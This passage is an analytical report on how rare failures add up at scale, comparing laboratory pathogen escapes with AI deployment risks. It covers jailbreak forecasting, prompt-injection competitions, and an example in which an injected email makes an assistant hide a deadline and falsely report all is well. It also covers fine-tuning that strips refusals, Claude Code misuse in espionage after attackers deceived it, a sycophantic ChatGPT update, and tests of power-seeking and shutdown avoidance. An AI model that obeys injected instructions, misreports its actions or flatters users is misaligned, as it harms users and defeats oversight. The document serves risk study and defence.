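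The distinction matters for oversight. If a worker caught the virus by accident, better containment might have prevented the epidemic. If researchers gave the virus to volunteers as a vaccine, it left the laboratory with permission, and the mistake was judging it weak enough to give to people.

The UC San Diego researchers found no sign that laboratory work had shaped the virus behind COVID-19. This is evidence against the virus having been altered in a laboratory, but an unaltered sample collected from nature could have escaped from one without leaving such a sign. WHO's advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but say they cannot rule out a laboratory accident without information they have requested and not received.

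### What the counts leave out

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports for accidents. They found 309 infections and eight deaths, involving 51 pathogens. They also found 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory. Mistakes in following procedures caused about 69% of the infections.

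Most of these infections have little to do with potential pandemics. A single type of *Salmonella* caused half of them, and one outbreak among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 cases. Only 14% involved pathogens in the two most dangerous of the four risk groups, not counting a few that countries classify differently. Strict precautions may partly explain this low share, but fewer people also work with such pathogens.

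The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections. Better reporting is a more plausible explanation than unusually careless staff, since many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents at all (Harper and Ross, 2023, *Lab accidents and biocontainment breaches*). Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be only "the tip of the iceberg". In a later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) extended the period by three years and counted 712 infections. Three more years are unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the total probably depends heavily on how researchers search.

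The records also give no reliable figure for how often an accident spreads. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues list 70 leaks since 1901, of which 80% caused cases in the community. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, also include ordinary infections and exposures, and find that 148 of 1,126 incidents, or 13%, led to outbreaks of five or more cases. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, write that none of the 11 infections reported to the CDC between 2004 and 2010 spread to anyone else. The percentages differ widely, mainly because the lists cover different kinds of event.

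Under-reporting does not always make the final risk estimate too low. Suppose records covering 1,000 laboratory-years show ten infections, one of which started an outbreak. The chance of infection is 1% a year and the chance that an infection spreads is 10%, so the chance of an outbreak is their product, 0.1% a year. If another 90 mild infections went unreported and none of them spread, the chance of infection rises to 10% and the chance of spread falls to 1%, but the product is still 0.1%. The estimate would be too low if the records missed an outbreak, such as one that officials blamed on contaminated meat. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more sensitive to under-reporting because they took the chance of spread from models. Counting any infections missing from their records would raise their estimate directly.

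Outbreaks often result from mundane failures. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* (2026) reports that, across 1,126 incidents, the strongest predictor of an outbreak was a failure to fully kill or disable a pathogen before handling it. Leaks of wastewater or infectious aerosols came next. The type of pathogen had much less influence on whether an outbreak occurred, though it strongly affected whether anyone died.

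### Where harm starts and where it falls

The term "laboratory-confined" is misleading because an accident can infect people outside the laboratory. Seven of the 11 people who fell ill in the Beijing outbreak caught SARS outside the institute, and in Lanzhou the leak reached whole neighbourhoods. If accidents could harm only laboratory staff, governments would have little need for special rules on pandemics to deal with them.

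The phrase also leaves out most of the ways an epidemic can begin. Natural outbreaks start when people catch a disease from animals. An attacker might steal a pathogen from a laboratory, but Lipsitch and Inglesby also warned that someone could recreate one elsewhere from published methods. Finished products can also cause harm. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, although it had passed the required safety tests. The vaccine and the infections it spread left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten.

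A laboratory accident starts in one place, and that is the best place to stop it. Halving any of the formula's three numbers halves the expected deaths, but some reductions take more work than others. At Sverdlovsk, someone needed to replace a filter. In Beijing, once the student had travelled home, officials had to find and quarantine hundreds of people, and they succeeded partly because SARS was relatively easy to trace. Nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu virus once it was widespread.

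Every later case in an outbreak caused by a laboratory accident depends on the first escape, so preventing that escape prevents them all. Each of the millions of uses of a public AI model, by contrast, can cause harm separately. Once other laboratories have samples of the pathogen, or can make the same virus from a published description, each of them can also start an outbreak, so preventing an escape from one laboratory is no longer enough.

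## How rare failures multiply across millions of users

A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses has a 99% chance of getting through a test of 10,000 questions without giving one. At the same failure rate, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers, on average, over its next billion uses.

### From one use to a billion

If a single use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the uses are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that every use goes well is then the product of all the separate probabilities, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure:

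aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply these together", and pᵢ is the probability that use number i fails. Each use has its own p because a request for a pasta recipe is much less likely to go wrong than a request for a nerve agent. If every use has the same p, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected number of failures is the sum of the probabilities, or n × p if they are all equal. It does not depend on independence. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, the two measures compare like this:

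| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The expected number of failures is the better measure when harms add up, as they do with bad medical advice or fraud, but aggregate risk matters more when a single failure would be a disaster.

ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, up from about one billion the previous December, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. At that volume, a failure rate of one per million prompts would produce 2,500 failures a day.

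In this calculation, n should count only the uses in which the failure could happen. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon. If 10,000 people each made 100 attempts in a year, n would be one million, while the year's total traffic would be about 900 billion prompts. Multiplying a failure rate from deliberately hostile tests by all traffic would therefore exaggerate the danger enormously.

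### What a clean test proves

A model that passes n tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate well above zero. If its failure rate is p, it will pass all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate for which this probability is below 5%, so the highest rate still allowed satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest rate still allowed is about 3/n.

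This is the rule of three, which also gave the upper limit of 0.15% a year for infections in American laboratories. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on a chatbot's failure rate is 0.03%. If the tests represented ordinary use, they would be compatible with as many as 750,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 scale. A developer would need three million clean tests to show that the rate is below one in a million. It would need 7.5 billion, equal to three days of ChatGPT's traffic, to show that it should expect less than one failure a day.

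The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. It holds only if the tests are a random sample of real uses and someone recognises every failure. Professional testers usually ask much harder questions than the public does, so a clean result from them is more reassuring about ordinary use than the rule suggests, though less reassuring about attacks that none of them thought of.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

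No developer can run billions of tests before each release, so researchers have tried to learn more from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions.

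Suppose a tester tries two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and both fail. One might work once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. A pass-or-fail test gives both the same result, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is close to succeeding.

Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by elicitation probability and measure how quickly the top of the ranking rises as they add queries. Say that the top query in every hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in every thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase:

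- for the top query in 10,000, the exponent is about 2.67, which is a probability of 0.2%;
- for the top query in 100,000, it is about 1.78, which is a probability of 1.7%.

If a developer's worst test query caused a failure once in 10,000 tries, the developer should expect real users to find a query that causes one about once in 60 tries.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard curves, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues chose one of these curves, the Gumbel distribution, and fitted it to only the ten highest scores in each test, so the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

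In the main experiment, an AI model without the usual restrictions wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the versions of both from before post-training.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues went from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was about fifty-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of hundreds or more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold.

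Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method is a large improvement over the simpler one, which underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, but it still did so 34% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also used tests of 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about twenty on average. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

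Another experiment involved no attackers. Businesses often give a model standing instructions before their customers use it, for example to act as a sales or medical assistant. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 such instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

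All of these results depend on the test queries resembling real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. They suggest drawing tests from past use or from a small trial release. A developer can also replay real conversations before release. But data on past use goes out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

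The size of the extrapolation is another problem. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. One day of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic was 2.5 million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. They expect the same pattern to continue at that scale, which is plausible, but they lacked the computing power to check.

### Measuring rare answers directly

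Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, as a substitute for harm. A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so this measure misses most of the ways it could fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a query, using another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

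Repeating the query is slow, because an answer that appears once in 10,000 tries takes tens of thousands of tries to measure. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They correct for the alteration by comparing how likely each version is to give each answer. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers. The original's rate of harmful answers is then half of 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

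This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple repetition. About 500 answers were enough to measure a probability near one in 10,000.

The results also show that a single answer reveals little about how a model will respond to repeated requests. Angell and colleagues gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests on one try. When the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 18%. A patient attacker can also repeat requests this way, unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

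Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to trick anyone. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of the 25 versions had a 19% chance. Someone who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe.

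They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst results among the other 70%. This was easier than predicting real use because they split the requests at random, so most of the 70% would have closely resembled requests in the 30%.

The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model such as ChatGPT, although OpenAI could. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. The method is an advance in measuring how often a known request leads to harm, but it does not measure how often people make such requests.

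### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from real use that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations that included explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users are in both groups.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that the percentages amount to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent.

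These are estimates of how many people in a possible crisis were talking to ChatGPT, not of how many it harmed. Someone counted here may have been ill for years before opening the app, and may have received a sensible answer.

Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This rate is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week, thoughts instead of explicit signs of planning, and young Americans instead of users worldwide.

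The share of American adults who make a suicide plan in a given year is a closer match, at between 1% and 2% in government surveys. If 1.5% of ChatGPT's users made such a plan during a year, and each showed signs of it to the chatbot in about five separate weeks, the weekly figure would be about 0.15%. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, which is only one of several conditions that can cause psychosis.

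OpenAI's percentages are therefore not high enough to be surprising. They could be much the same whether ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health or had made tens of thousands of people worse.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.02% of users had symptoms and the system wrongly flagged another 0.05%, it would flag 0.07% in total, and five of every seven flags would be false alarms.

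Estimating harm from exposure first requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unwanted responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. But it gives no rate for real conversations before or after the update, so outsiders can't work out how many bad responses remained. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, which would be about 1.25 million messages a day if users send 2.5 billion. There would be 12,500 bad replies a day if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of those messages, and 125 if it did so to 0.01%.

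The updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time on test conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definition of a bad response is also uncertain.

Hospital records come closer to measuring harm. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people having their first psychotic episode. This might mean chatbots help trigger the illness in some people, but people who are becoming ill may also spend more time talking to chatbots. The 61% also can't give a rate per user, because it describes only people who had already become patients. Some families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and those cases may reveal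 more about what happened in individual conversations.

ChatGPT has grown since OpenAI made its estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new rates of crisis. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, said that ChatGPT alone had passed that number by early December, with more than 100 million paying users.

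Multiplying the new total by the 2025 percentages would not give a reliable estimate for today. The users, the models and the ways people use them have all changed, and OpenAI said at the time that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Still, if a harm affects a constant share of users, 50% more users means 50% more cases. To keep the number of cases level, the developer would have to cut the rate by a third.

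### Harms that add up and harms that spread

If the number of users doubles and nothing else changes, the number of separate harms, such as cases of bad advice, roughly doubles. It may grow a little faster if new users are more vulnerable than early ones, or more slowly if the developer fixes problems as they appear.

Cases in an outbreak multiply. If every infected person infects two more, the first case leads to 1,024 new infections in the tenth round and more than a million in the twentieth. For a disease like flu, with about three days between rounds, twenty rounds take about two months. Immunity and quarantine eventually slow the spread, but once an outbreak has begun, the number of cases depends little on how many experiments the laboratory ran.

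Two hazards can therefore have the same expected toll and still need different treatment. Imagine a chatbot whose separate failures kill an average of 1,000 people a year, and a laboratory with a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected toll of each is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chatbot deaths are independent, they will number between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years, while the laboratory will most likely never kill anyone.

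If someone linked the first hundred deaths to the chatbot, its developer could learn from them and might prevent most of the rest, whereas the laboratory's first serious failure could start the pandemic. This difference is the best statistical argument for watching AI models closely after release.

The argument does not work for an AI failure that starts something that can spread. If a chatbot helped someone make a contagious virus, that would be one bad answer among billions, but the virus could then spread without the chatbot. A developer can't wait for the first hundred such failures to learn from them. It has to keep the aggregate risk very low from the first day, and the rule of three shows how hard that is to prove with ordinary tests.

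### When one flaw reaches every user

Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot depends on identical weights, so the failures they encounter are often not independent. Suppose a million people use a model and each has a 1% chance of suffering some failure. If the failures are independent, about 10,000 people will be affected, almost always between 9,800 and 10,200. If the failures all depend on one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that all million are.

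The expected number is 10,000 in both cases. The aggregate risk drops from near certainty in the first case to 1% in the second, yet many people would find the second more worrying. Aggregate risk measures only the chance that at least one thing goes wrong, so it is a poor guide when many things might go wrong together.

One test before release would reveal a flaw that appears in every conversation. Flaws that arise when something changes are harder to find. In April 2025, for instance, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. Platformer writes that this pushed some users into "strange and harmful spirals of delusion". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Even millions of tests of the previous version without a failure would not have established an upper limit on the new version's failure rate.

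Attackers can also create a correlated failure without any change to the model. Most will fail while each has to search for a jailbreak alone, but once someone posts a wording that works, everyone who reads it is more likely to succeed. Phi-4's jump from less than one in a million to 19% shows how much wording can matter, although the jump came from ordinary rephrasing, not an attack.

Shared weights make corrections faster as well. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 changes had reduced unwanted responses by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, and users did not have to install anything or know about the changes. No health agency could vaccinate 800 million people that quickly. But this works only while the developer runs the model, since copies that people have downloaded keep the flaw.

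## How integrations, agents and users create hazards after release

Two products can run on the same model weights and carry very different risks. Much depends on what the model can read, what it can do and who acts on its output, and the developer decides little of this during training.

Suppose three companies build products on the same model. One is a chat app that answers questions. Another is an email assistant that reads a user's inbox, sends replies and keeps a memory of earlier tasks. The last is a coding agent that edits a company's software and holds passwords and digital keys to the company's other systems.

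| | Chat app | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | What the user types or uploads | Years of private mail, plus its own notes | Source code, settings, passwords |
| What it can do | Produce text | Send, delete and mark messages | Run commands, change software, log in elsewhere |
| Outside text it may obey | Little, unless it searches the web | An email from any stranger | Code and comments that outsiders wrote |
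| Who relies on it | The user | The user and everyone they write to | The company and its customers |

If the model misinterprets one task in 10,000 in each product, a failure in the chat app gives the user a wrong answer, which they may notice. A failure in the email assistant could send a confidential contract to a competitor, and one in the coding agent could delete a customer database. Measuring only the failure rate would make the three products look equally safe.

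Engineers usually assess safety in a particular setting, such as the roads and speed limits a self-driving car will encounter. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They write that work on frontier models typically concerns "upstream" safety, or what a model might do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb.

No single party knows everything about how a released model is being used. The developer knows the model best and can read incoming requests if it runs the model itself, but it may not know that a request comes from an assistant with permission to send email. The assistant's maker chose that permission but usually can't inspect or alter the model's weights. The user knows which message in the inbox matters most, but not what instructions the maker gave the model.

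Different people also control the fixes. The chat app's maker is often the model's developer, so it can change both the app and the model. The email assistant's maker can require users to approve each outgoing message. A company that uses the coding agent can give it credentials for a test copy of the database instead of the real one. These safeguards help even if the model never improves, but the model's developer can't add them to a product it doesn't know about.

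### Damage without an attacker

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that failed to find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read through the computer's stored settings instead and exposed passwords for live systems. Nobody had attacked it or asked for the passwords.

Testing the model alone would have missed this hazard, which arose only because a file was missing and the assistant could read passwords stored on the computer. The developer could train the model to stop and ask when a file is missing, but it would have been simpler for the customer to keep the passwords where the assistant couldn't read them.

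*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count can't give a failure rate without the number of agents in use. The list is still evidence that the password leak was not an isolated event.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An assistant that reads private mail but can't send anything or open web pages has few ways to leak it. If another team later lets the assistant send messages, it can leak everything it reads.

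### Grok's images on X

Integration can also give an existing kind of abuse a much larger audience. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and it posted the result publicly.

On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children and put the total at just over three million.

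The group estimated that 23,000 of these images showed children, based on finding 101 in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. The sample can't support that, partly because the group's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear. But even the low end of the range is more than 1,600 images a day.

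Software for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok added a tool that needed no skill, inside a social network where the victim's friends and colleagues might see the result.

X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8. The following week it said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

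xAI owned both Grok and the platform X, so it could not say, as developers often can, that it did not know how another company was using its model. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires very large platforms to look for and reduce the risks of their services. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

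IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the Grok platform despite the January restrictions. In July, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making...* (2026), the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

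An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against producing such material. This duty applies before release, although the harm it addresses appeared afterward. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule while the Commission was still investigating X under the older one.

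### Hostile instructions in ordinary content

Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the outside content as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow.

For example, a user asks an email assistant whether anything is urgent. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and reports that all is well. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used this scenario.

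*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 frontier models. The agents had rules to follow and mock tools to use in 44 simulated settings, such as finance, healthcare and customer support. One participant got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

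Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents in a month. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in outside content and in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

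These figures suggest that connecting a model to outside content adds a serious weakness, but they don't measure it precisely. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so the hidden attacks may have involved different people or easier tasks.

Zou and colleagues also found that attacks on one model often worked on others, including two that had not been in the competition. Companies that buy from different developers may therefore still have agents vulnerable to the same attacks. More capable models were not consistently harder to fool, so product makers can't count on better models to solve the problem.

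In the follow-up, an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also hid what it had done. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These per-attempt rates are not comparable with the earlier 27.1%, which was measured per session on a different task.

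Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is rarely true of real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not a forecast of real attacks. But an attacker can send the same email to 100,000 people. If it compromised only one assistant in 2,000, a tenth of the lowest rate in the competition, that would still be 50 assistants.

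Google looked for real attacks in a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most of the hidden instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and seemed unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low starting point. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email, so the scan doesn't measure the email assistant's main exposure.

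The threat has since become more practical. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, and another corrupted an agent's memory. An injection lasts longer in memory because a false note can affect later tasks even after the user deletes the email it came from. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

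The victim of an injected instruction is usually the last to find out. The assistant's maker can log every action, but the logs are long and few users would read them. Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, and email providers can filter some of them out. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The maker's most dependable option is to limit what a deceived assistant can do.

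### Customers who retrain a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. This produces new weights, but the developer tested only the original ones.

Extra training by a customer can weaken a model's refusals even if the examples are harmless, because it changes weights that also affect how the model handles dangerous requests. A customer who rewards prompt, obliging answers may end up with a model that complies with requests it should refuse. If the training was meant to improve how the model drafts contracts, the customer will probably check the contracts and may never test the refusals.

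When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers, the developer can screen the training examples and test the new version before the customer uses it. A customer who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model privately and deliberately remove its refusals. The customer may then be the only person who knows the altered model exists.

### Harm that builds over weeks

Some conversations become dangerous gradually. A question about how much of a medicine is safe is ordinary on its own, but it is more worrying if the same person said they felt hopeless the day before. A test that scores one answer at a time can't detect this. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model flatter users, could do more harm to someone who returned to the same delusion every night than to someone who asked it one question.

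OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to consider earlier parts of a conversation when judging a request. For risks that develop across separate conversations, another model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, called "safety summaries". OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

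In tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harming others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. These outcomes would leave very different numbers of people at risk. These tests, like OpenAI's 2025 tests, used deliberately difficult conversations, which do not represent ordinary use.

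The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An incorrect summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as someone in crisis. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference in everyday chats, but a few bad experiences might not show up in an average.

OpenAI can make these improvements because it runs both the model and the app, and keeps the conversation history. If another company builds a companionship app on the same model, past conversations may be stored on that company's servers. OpenAI would then see a series of separate requests, and the app's maker might have no specialists to recognise the pattern.

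### Misuse that adapts to safeguards

Unlike accidents, misuse involves people who can change their approach when a developer prepares for it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

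The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far more than human operators could have made.

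Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful uses, but the attackers lied about their purpose and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation while it banned accounts and notified the victims.

Claude also made mistakes, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the main source for this account and has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. The 80% to 90% figure is its own estimate of Claude's share of the work, but the exact share matters less than the fact that a few intrusions succeeded.

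A year later, this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers included state spies, financially motivated criminals and a lone political activist. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it.

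In another case, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning accounts works less well against stolen keys, because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. The customer may be the first to notice the misuse if it checks its bill.

Reports from outside AI developers are also beginning to appear. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency disclosed the country's first data breach carried out with an AI agent. A developer can still see things that no single victim can. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its automatic detection.

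### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that developers have been wrong to look for safety in the model itself. They say most questions about misuse have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use the model.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is near and the details are attached. A model that writes it has no access to the attachment, so it can't distinguish the criminal's request from an office manager's. To prevent all phishing, it would have to refuse to write emails.

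Accurate model outputs can also be used for propaganda, because true statements can mislead. Research has found that accurate but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy far more than false ones did. A model that never produced a falsehood could still summarise real news stories for someone who planned to present them deceptively.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also recommend that whoever runs a model monitor accounts for misuse, since it is easier to detect across hundreds of requests than in one. They acknowledge that downstream defences place a large burden on the rest of society.

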